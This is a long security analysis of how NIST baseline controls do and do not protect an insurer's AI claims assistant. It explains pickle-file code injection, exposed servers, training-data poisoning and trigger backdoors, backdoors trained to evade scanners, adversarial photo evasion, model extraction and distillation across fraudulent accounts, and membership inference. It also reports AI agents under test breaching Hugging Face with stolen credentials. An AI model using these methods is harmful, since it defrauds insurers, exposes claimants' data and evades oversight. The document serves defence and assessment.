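Some file formats allow the model the insurer downloads to contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which developers have often used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. One of those instructions can call a function on the computer that opens the file. An attacker can add a call that connects to his own server. When the insurer's engineer loads the model, the call runs with her permissions. The weights then load as usual, and the assistant may work normally.

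Kiribuchi and colleagues call this code injection and match it to an ATLAS entry for unsafe machine learning files. They distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the harmful behavior is in the weights. The distinction matters for defense because a scanner can look for injected code by searching a file for function calls, although an attacker may disguise them. For this attack at least, knowing what to search for supplies the detail missing from NIST's advice on scanning model artifacts.

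SR-11 is worded to address counterfeits, and a malicious model uploaded by its real author is not a counterfeit. SI-7 detects changes from a version that the organization has recorded as good, so a file that was malicious when it arrived will pass every later check. Even SI-7(15), which is only in the high baseline, mainly establishes who signed the software. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their entry on model supply chains, warning that a trusted supplier may have been compromised without knowing it.

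Two simpler measures work better. The insurer can accept weights only in a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and descriptive information but no executable code. It can also open every new model first on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or internet access. Both measures fit under least functionality (CM-7), a control in the moderate baseline that requires organizations to disable functions they do not need. Some models also come with their own Python scripts, which the insurer would have to review or refuse.

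An assessor can check the first measure with a harmless pickle file that writes a line to a log when someone opens it. If the line appears, the control has failed. The baseline therefore allows for an effective, easily tested safeguard, but an engineer reading it would think of that safeguard only if she already knew that loading a model can run code. An overlay could fix this by adding one sentence about file formats.

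In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset, rather than a model file, to exploit a similar weakness at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the dataset exploited two flaws in the company's processing pipeline that let it run code on one of the machines handling uploads. From there the attackers gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and moved on to other internal systems. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

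The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to Associated Press (2026), OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Scanning for known vulnerabilities would not have found such a flaw. The sequence of events also suggests that the machine that opened uploads was not separated enough from the server beneath it and had too many useful credentials within its reach. The baseline has controls for both weaknesses. A company that opens strangers' files all day needs to apply those controls much more strictly than an insurer that downloads a new model twice a year.

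### Servers open to the internet

An engineer starts a second inference server to try out a newly fine-tuned model. A colleague wants to use it from home, so the engineer opens it to outside connections and then forgets about it. The server software doesn't require a login by default. Within days, a stranger searching the internet for such servers finds it.

The stranger can now run his own work at the insurer's expense or question the model about past claimants. Whether he can pay himself depends on where the insurer keeps the payment tool's credentials. If they are on the inference server, he may be able to use them. If a separate application holds them and checks every request, access to the model isn't enough to get the money.

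Two controls in the baseline would stop this attack almost completely. Access enforcement requires the server to check permissions, and SC-7(5) would have blocked the outside connection unless someone had approved it. An assessor can test both in a few minutes by trying to connect from outside the company.

However, the assessor has to know that the server exists. The moderate baseline requires an inventory of system components and automated detection of unauthorized ones (CM-8(3)), but an engineer may run a weekend experiment in a cloud account that nobody monitors. Kressel and colleagues warn that configuration errors can go unnoticed, especially when a system combines components with different settings.

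Their table also shows why a crosswalk is a poor substitute for thinking through the attack. The entry on insecure APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model) recommends strong authentication. But its listed controls omit access enforcement and boundary protection, which both appear elsewhere in the table. An insurer that followed only this entry could scan the server for vulnerabilities and still leave it open.

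Scanning can also miss exposed servers. RAND cites ShadowRay, a campaign that the security company Oligo described in March 2024 as the first known attack on AI workloads in active use. The attackers targeted servers running Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray accepted jobs without a login. Its developer disputed that this was a vulnerability because it expected customers to run Ray inside a protected network, so some scanners did not report it. An organization with open Ray servers could therefore have had a clean scan without having the boundary protection it needed.

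### The same controls against a state attacker

A leading AI developer is a likelier target for intelligence agencies than an insurer with a claims assistant, and it has more to lose. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

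RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, to work out what protection such models need. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each with a benchmark list of measures that includes everything in the levels below.

| Level | Attackers a system should be able to stop | Examples of added measures |
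|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
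| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information, eight independent layers |

The moderate baseline's controls are spread across several of RAND's levels, with many at SL1 and SL2. SL3 adds the measures in SP 800-171, a NIST standard for contractors that draws heavily on the moderate baseline, along with many others. SL4 adds FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact systems, also among many other measures. An organization that has implemented only the moderate baseline therefore falls short of what RAND expects for stopping a criminal syndicate, and far short of what it expects for stopping a state. NIST likewise warns that its baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats.

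Part of the shortfall comes from how strictly an organization implements a control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial overlay on SP 800-53 for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The overlay leaves NIST's requirements unchanged, so it shows how the same requirement can be implemented at two different levels of strictness.

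SC-7 allows an organization to connect to external networks only through managed interfaces such as firewalls. The insurer complies by installing a firewall and maintaining its rules, while Thiergart and colleagues prohibit external network connections altogether. For CM-7(5), the insurer keeps a list of approved programs. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and cryptographically signed code near the weights, and ban interactive programming there. If an assessor asks only whether each control is in place, both organizations pass.

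A state attacker may also know of many software flaws that no vendor has discovered. Patching and scanning do nothing about those, which is why RAND wants several independent layers at the higher levels. It also wants protections that still work after an attacker has broken in. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights:

time to copy the model = effective size of the weights / maximum output rate

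RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But a thief could compress the weights or take only the most useful part, so RAND advises assuming that their effective size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about 29 years. With the same tenfold reduction, the insurer's 16-gigabyte model would take five and a half months.

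The limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove 100 gigabytes, the effective size of the one-terabyte model, in two months. That far exceeds RAND's example of a total limit, 1 percent of the weights a year.

Thiergart and colleagues place their bandwidth limit under SC-7(10), a control enhancement that is in the catalog but in none of the three baselines. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, and that it may make training across several sites infeasible. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

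Some of the necessary protection lies outside the catalog or doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues found no direct equivalent in SP 800-53 for their facility construction requirements, taken from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They also say that current AI chips don't meet SL5's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and Thiergart and colleagues are working toward achieving it in 2028 or 2029.

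These levels rest on expert judgment rather than trials against real intelligence agencies. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore better evidence that a moderate baseline is too weak for this purpose than that any particular list of measures would be strong enough.

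Protecting the weights also doesn't protect what a developer's employees know. In early 2023, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). Limiting output speed would do little to prevent this kind of theft, because a useful idea may fit in a short message.

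*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to algorithmic insights and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Its two lowest security levels mostly build on ordinary company practice. The two highest could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would change how researchers do their jobs.

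The insurer can ignore most of this for now, but advanced attacks may not stay limited to states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already found an unreported vulnerability. If criminals can do the same, isolation and layered defenses will matter to ordinary companies too.

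### How often ordinary failures are to blame

Supporters of existing controls often say that most AI security incidents begin with ordinary failures. The cases above fit that claim, since they involved a contractor's login, a compromised open-source tool, unsafe handling of an uploaded file and servers that required no login. But a handful of well-publicized cases can't show that this is true of most incidents.

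RAND's list of attacks looks more systematic. Only five of its 38 methods are specific to AI, and a thief could use the other 87 percent against other valuable data. However, the list covers ways to steal weights and leaves out training data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not run code. RAND included a method if it found evidence of one successful use in the real world, or sometimes on expert testimony alone. Each method therefore counts equally, whether criminals use it every day or a spy agency used it once.

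ATLAS covers more kinds of attack, but it combines observed attacks with demonstrations by researchers and security teams. Researchers tend to demonstrate new techniques, so a count of ATLAS entries would probably understate ordinary causes, such as a stolen password used to log in to an AI server.

National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of real incidents based on public records will therefore tend to miss the attacks that a moderate baseline is least able to stop.

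Even with complete records, people would have to agree on what counts as the cause. The Hugging Face attack could be classified as an ordinary failure because of how the attackers got in, or as an AI incident because of who they were. Even if a survey found that nearly all breached companies lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, companies that escaped a breach might have lacked those controls just as often. The survey would have to compare the two groups to show that missing controls led to the breaches.

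## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Controls on storage, downloads and network access protect a model's files but don't show what the model learned from its training data. An attacker who influences that data can leave a backdoor in the weights without breaking into anything.

### How a poisoned example becomes a backdoor

Suppose the owner of several repair shops sends the insurer honest claims for small repairs and writes "finished to courtesy grade" in every estimate. He leaves out some of the photographs. Employees approve the claims anyway, because requesting a missing photograph for a $150 repair costs more than it saves. A few months later, these claims enter the fine-tuning data with the recorded decision "approve".

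Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each recorded decision more likely. Missing photographs normally count against a claim, but not in the shop owner's claims, which the phrase distinguishes from the rest. The model can therefore reduce its error by treating the phrase as a reason to approve. If the model learns this, he can put the phrase in an estimate for damage that never happened and claim $1,900, just under the limit for automatic payment.

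The phrase is the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study by Microsoft researchers, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two behaviors:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here y is the output, p_b is the model's normal behavior and p_t is the behavior the attacker wants. Ordinary testing almost always measures p_b, because testers don't know T.

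The insurer is also exposed through the model it downloads. An attacker can publish web pages that the model's developer later collects for training, or fine-tune an open-weight model and upload the result. In the second case, the attacker controls all the fine-tuning data and can make the model switch behavior more cleanly by including the same requests with and without the trigger, each with a different answer.

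### Altered data and authentic data

Access and integrity controls work well against an intruder who breaks into the claims database and changes 300 rejections to approvals. AC-3 and AC-6 limit who can write to the database. Under SI-7, the insurer can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record, for each closed claim. If the insurer recomputes the hashes before fine-tuning and any of them don't match the originals, the job stops. An assessor can test this by changing one record in a copy of the data.

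The shop owner's data is harmful but authentic, so every hash matches. Each estimate is exactly what he sent, and each decision is the one an employee made. The hash of a hostile web page also matches if a developer's software copies the page correctly. When the developer signs the model it trained on such data, that signature is valid too.

Five controls in the catalog might seem to help:

| Control | Lowest baseline | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
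|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Moderate | The claims and weights haven't changed since the insurer recorded them | Whether they were harmless at that point |
| SR-4, provenance | None | Where a model or data set came from and who handled it | What the model learned from it |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Low | The model is not a counterfeit | Whether the real developer trained it on poisoned data |
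| SI-10, input validation | Moderate | Each record has a permitted format and permitted values | What hundreds of valid records teach together |
| SA-11, developer testing | Moderate | How the model behaved on the inputs tested | How it behaves when an untested trigger appears |

Provenance records are often bills of materials, which list a product's components. Kressel and colleagues recommend them for AI systems, but note that even those for ordinary software are not widely used. They also doubt that a software bill of materials would stop attackers who compromise the process that produces the software, as in the SolarWinds attack, where a software company's own build process put malicious code into signed updates.

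A list of this kind is less informative for a model than for software. An insurer can look up the known flaws in version 2.3 of a software library, but there is nothing to look up for "web pages collected in March". Kressel and colleagues add that vendors of commercial language models don't describe their enormous training sets well. The record also has to refer to the exact file in use, because knowing who trained the original model doesn't show whether a modified copy is safe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model can insert hidden behavior.

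SI-10 fails against the shop owner because it checks records one at a time. The insurer could search the whole data set for phrases that appear almost only in approved claims. This search would also find many innocent phrases, such as the standard wording of a reliable repair chain, and someone would have to judge each one.

SA-11 lets each organization set the depth and coverage of testing, but no organization can test a language model for every possible trigger. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 10^22 five-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

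### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a large training set dilutes a few hundred bad examples. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

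Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, increased by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-weight model. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

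Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

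This makes spot checks less reliable than they seem. If 250 of the insurer's 100,000 settled claims are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one. She would still have to recognize it, and it looks like an ordinary claim.

But 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may require more examples. Their largest model is also small by current standards. They put the documents straight into the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model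 switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether backdoors planted during the first training stage survive clean versions of the later stages. One way of writing the poisoned documents produced a backdoor that survived in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, while another produced a much weaker one. After the first stage, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning. However, these results came from a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, hundreds of times the share in Souly's largest model. Together, the two studies don't show that 250 documents are enough for a lasting backdoor in a finished agent.

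Other kinds of poisoning may fade more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added biased posts to public discussions in the training data to make models favor one entity over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with around a billion weights kept less than 15 percent. This may be because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive during that training.

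Nobody knows how common such attacks are outside the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no publicly documented case in which forensic analysis confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. This may be because attackers have easier options, as the stolen credentials and exposed servers described earlier suggest, or because defenders can't find the backdoors that exist.

### What backdoor scanners can find

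Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 settings. It then collects the fragments that recur most often and tests each by putting it in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger is detectable because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output usually becomes less random.

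The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still make no errors on 13 about a quarter of the time.

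Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defense. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The scanner would suit an uploaded model with a secret password better than the shop owner's phrase, which sits in the middle of a long estimate.

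A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This experiment tested the idea that models leak their poisoned examples, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the scanner has little to analyze if models leak this few of them.

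Hughes and colleagues ran a broader test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. The insurer would be in roughly this position with a downloaded model, since it knows to look for undeserved approvals.

The most successful search by Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, which a real defender could not have known to include, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated search methods never recovered it. In one model, 97 percent of the random candidates also changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place there did not help identify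 it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though they consider it suspicious in itself when a model is so easy to manipulate.

People disagree about whether a defender must know the attacker's goal to find a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this knowledge is essential because models contain countless harmless triggers. For instance, a prompt that begins with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no such knowledge and look for signs that poisoned training leaves behind. These results suggest that a defender doesn't always need to know the attacker's goal, but the results apply only to backdoors that leave those signs.

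An attacker can also train a model to hide its backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger directly from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The researchers then played an attacker who knew about the method and trained the model to suppress the warning sign it looks for. The method recovered neither of the two triggers tested this way, and both backdoors still worked every time. An assessor should therefore ask whether a scanner's published detection rate includes tests against attackers who knew how the scanner worked.

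Testers need to inspect an agent's tool calls as well as its answers. The backdoored agent in *SilentCall* (2026) gives the user the same response with or without the trigger, but when the system date is in 2026, it also makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials. Even a tester who inspected every tool call would miss this if she ran all her tests with a 2025 date.

Some poisoning works without a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about models that consistently write insecure code. The equivalent for the insurer would be an assistant that always favors one repair chain. Searching for a trigger would not find this poisoning, but ordinary payment audits might, because the bias would be present every day.

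### Writing these defenses as supply-chain controls

Kressel and colleagues' table shows that the catalog offers little specifically against poisoned models. The entry for model poisoning lists only one control, supply chain controls and processes (SR-3). In the accompanying text, they recommend restricting access, testing continually and recording how the data and the model normally look, but the entry lists no controls for these measures. They also warn that attacks may go undetected "even with vigilant monitoring and testing".

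Other entries in the table are longer. The data poisoning entry includes boundary protection, protection of data in transit (SC-8), system monitoring (SI-4) and input validation. The backdoor entry adds penetration testing (CA-8), vulnerability scanning and integrity checks. But many of these controls target intruders and altered files, so an insurer that combined all three entries would still have to rely mostly on input checks, monitoring and testing to guard against the shop owner. Kressel and colleagues also warn that an organization's trusted reference data may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative, which weakens any comparison with it.

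Supporters of tailoring can rightly reply that the wording of existing supply-chain and development controls covers curating data, recording its origin and testing the model. Under SR-3, the insurer could require that no repair shop, bank account or address contribute more than 20 claims to a fine-tuning set. The limit should be a number instead of a percentage, because Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. An assessor could check compliance with a database query. Still, nobody has established a safe number for insurance claims, and an owner with 15 shops under different names and bank accounts could get 300 claims through.

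The moderate baseline omits SR-4, but the insurer has good reason to add it. Under SR-4, the insurer could record which claims went into each version of the model. This wouldn't prevent poisoning, but if an investigator later uncovered the shop owner's fraud, the insurer could find his claims, remove them and fine-tune again from a model that hadn't been trained on them. Without the record, it might have to discard every version trained since he became a customer.

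Testing can also be more specific than SA-11 requires. The insurer could keep 2,000 old claims out of training, have each new version of the assistant decide them, and ask an employee to review every claim that the new version approves but the previous one refused. This should catch a model that has become generally too lenient. It would catch the shop owner only if his phrase appeared in a test claim that deserved refusal.

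These measures work on data that the insurer holds. When it downloads a model, the insurer can choose a developer that describes how it collects and filters text, and it can scan the model. It can't inspect training data that the developer hasn't released. A tailored control could require the developer to provide this information, but a company downloading a free model has little power to insist.

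An assessor can therefore verify that the insurer followed its procedures, but not that the model is free of backdoors. A new AI control family would have the same problem until somebody develops a better test.

In the meantime, limits outside the model reduce the loss even if nobody finds the backdoor. The $2,000 limit and the payment freeze both apply to the shop owner's false claims. The protection is weaker for larger claims, because the employee who approves them reads a draft decision written by the same backdoored assistant and may trust it.

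## Evasion, model extraction and data leakage through permitted queries

The shop owner had to get his claims into the training data before he could exploit them. Other attackers only need to use the finished assistant the way the insurer intends. They submit a claim, read the answer, and submit another if they want to know more. Access enforcement (AC-3) checks whether someone is allowed to submit a claim, so it doesn't stop these attackers, who have permission. Each claim also has a permitted format and can look ordinary to an employee who reads it in isolation.

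An attacker who can only send permitted queries may still be able to get a wrong decision with an altered photograph, train a copy of the model on its answers, or learn about people in its training data. In their entry on insecure APIs, Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that authorized users may abuse their access and refer readers to their controls on insider threats. Many of those controls, such as separating employees' duties and supervising maintenance staff, have no effect on a customer.

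### A photograph that changes the answer

Suppose the assistant sends each photograph to an image model, *f*, which labels the damage "fresh" or "old". To the model, a photograph *x* is a list of brightness values. In an evasion attack, someone looks for a small change, *δ*, that alters the label:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ η

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and η is the largest change the attacker allows, which might be two levels of brightness per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

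A driver wants his insurer to pay for a three-year-old dent in his car door. In this simplified example, the insurer's image model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "fresh" if the total is above zero. His photograph has a million pixels and scores −3. Every weight is either +0.000002 or −0.000002. He brightens each pixel with a positive weight by two levels and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by two. Each change adds 0.000004 to the score, so the total rises by 4, to +1, and the label changes to "fresh".

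Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. A model can therefore handle random noise from a poor camera and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Real image models are more complicated, but an attacker with the weights can calculate how the score responds to each pixel and make a similar change. If the insurer uses a public image model, the attacker can download it and practice on it. An attacker without the weights can try variations and observe the answers. Kressel and colleagues point out that attackers can also use software libraries that researchers wrote to study such attacks, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

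Input validation (SI-10) lets the insurer specify a file type, a minimum resolution and a maximum size. The altered photograph meets all these requirements, and every brightness value is still a whole number between 0 and 255. To reject it, the insurer would need a definition of a valid photograph that includes the original but not the altered copy. Nobody knows how to write such a definition as a list of permitted values.

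Under SI-10(5), the insurer could instead restrict where photographs come from, accepting only those that its own phone app takes and sends directly. This would make editing individual pixels much harder. None of the baselines include that enhancement, though NIST names it as a candidate for its predictive AI overlay. It also doesn't stop the attacks Kressel and colleagues describe, in which someone alters the physical scene, for example with a patch that deceives an image classifier.

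Kressel and colleagues' entry on evasion lists SI-10 and two enhancements outside the moderate baseline. Monitoring accounts for atypical use (AC-2(12)) might catch a driver who submits forty versions of the same door photograph, but not one who prepared his photograph using a copy of the model. Detecting unsanctioned information (AC-4(15)) applies to information moving between security domains, and the insurer expects to receive photographs of cars. The researchers concede that carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent.

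NIST matches evasion to four controls, but only impact analysis (CM-4) is in the moderate baseline. All four involve studying or testing the model, so none would stop the altered photograph when someone submits it. The most useful is SA-15(1), on quality metrics, for which NIST suggests benchmarks for resilience against known attacks.

One such metric is robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a model still labels correctly after testers have altered them to fool it. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly before an attack and 400 after it, its ordinary accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy is 40 percent. A stronger attack might lower the robust accuracy further, so the insurer should record which attack the testers used and how much they allowed it to change each photograph. Without that record, a supplier could pass by testing against a weak attack.

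Switching to another type of model probably won't solve the problem. Kiribuchi and colleagues list published evasion attacks on neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbor methods and language models. These demonstrations are good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but they are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against this insurer, because researchers often assume access to the model's internals or a very large number of queries.

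Human review works better against the driver than against the shop owner's backdoor. The dent still looks old to a person because the changes are too small to see. If employees inspect a random 5 percent of automatic payments, they will probably miss a single false claim but have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of 20. Kressel and colleagues also suggest human review or spot checks for a related attack, in which someone alters a document to mislead the software that reads it.

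### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can extract a model using only its answers, without breaking in to steal the weights file. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish several targets of extraction, including the weights themselves, the model's decision boundaries, and its overall behavior.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what he wants and how much information each answer contains. A simple model might score a claim by multiplying 20 facts by 20 weights and adding a constant. If it returns the exact score, the attacker can use 21 well-chosen claims to get 21 equations and solve for all the weights and the constant. He learns much less from each claim if the model returns only "approve" or "refuse". Kiribuchi and colleagues therefore describe withholding unnecessary details, such as confidence scores, as a basic defense.

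Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a useful rule. Suppose the assistant approves bumper repairs without a photograph up to some price below $1,024. An attacker who starts at $512 and halves the range with each claim can find the limit to the nearest dollar in ten claims, which is too few for any practical query limit to prevent.

Language models have billions of weights, which makes them harder to copy exactly, but their owners can't hide the answers, because customers pay for the text. AI developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, which they call distillation. Outsiders who distill a competitor's model without permission use the same technique, so a monitoring program can't tell authorized from unauthorized distillation by the content of a single query.

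The insurer is a less convenient target than a company that sells access to its model, because each test claim requires a policy. But a fraud ring with a copy of the model could test false claims on it without alerting anyone. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe extraction as a stepping stone to evasion and to attacks on training data.

### Query limits and many accounts

Limiting how many questions each account may ask seems an obvious defense against large-scale copying. The time an attacker needs is

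days = answers needed / (accounts × daily limit per account)

If an attacker needs a million answers and each account may ask 100 questions a day, one account would take more than 27 years, while a thousand accounts would take ten days. If the provider halves the limit, the attacker must open another thousand accounts to finish in the same time, but every honest customer can ask only half as many questions. NIST acknowledges a similar weakness in AC-10, which limits how many sessions an account may have open at once but does not address one person using several accounts.

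In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The targeted capabilities included coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning.

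That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a lifetime limit of 1,000 would not have affected an average account. But Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so these averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A limit might have caught some of them while missing most of the 24,000.

The individual prompts looked harmless. One typical prompt told the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, a request an honest customer might also make. Anthropic says the attack became visible when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in a synchronized pattern. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

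Anthropic responded by using programs to look for coordinated activity, tightening verification for the account types attackers exploited most, and sharing technical evidence with other companies. It is also developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. These measures have to keep up with attackers who adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

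The case is partly an ordinary failure of access control, because Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China and the accounts got around that restriction. Identity proofing (IA-12), which is in the moderate baseline, is therefore relevant, but it mainly makes false accounts more expensive. If stricter checks added $20 to the cost of each, 20,000 accounts would cost an extra $400,000, far less than the tens of millions of dollars that training a leading model can cost.

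These figures all come from Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports them as the company's claims. Anthropic competes with the three developers and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified them with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other evidence, but it doesn't publish the underlying records. It also doesn't measure how much the answers improved the developers' models, though it asserts that their progress depends significantly on copied capabilities. Anthropic's claims are fairly strong evidence that attackers spread queries over many accounts, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained.

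### What answers reveal about training records

The insurer can restrict a medical report to three employees, but those permissions don't protect whatever the model retains from it after fine-tuning. Anyone allowed to query the assistant can try to extract that information.

Membership inference is an attempt to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where being in the data reveals that a person defaulted. At the insurer, the same attack could reveal that someone had made an injury claim.

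The attack works because a model often behaves differently on examples it was trained on, for instance by predicting them with more confidence. To learn to recognize the difference, an attacker trains several models of his own, called shadow models, to imitate the target. He knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so he can train another model to distinguish their answers on those records from their answers on other records. He then applies this model to the insurer's answers about the person he is interested in.

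In attribute inference, an attacker who knows a claimant's age and gender uses the model to estimate a sensitive detail about that person. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the whole data set, such as the proportion of claims from one district.

A generative model may also memorize an unusual passage during fine-tuning and repeat it. A claimant's former husband could type her name, the date of her accident and the first line of her doctor's letter, then ask the assistant to continue. NIST writes in its taxonomy that in such attacks "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". People close to the victim may therefore pose a greater risk than strangers.

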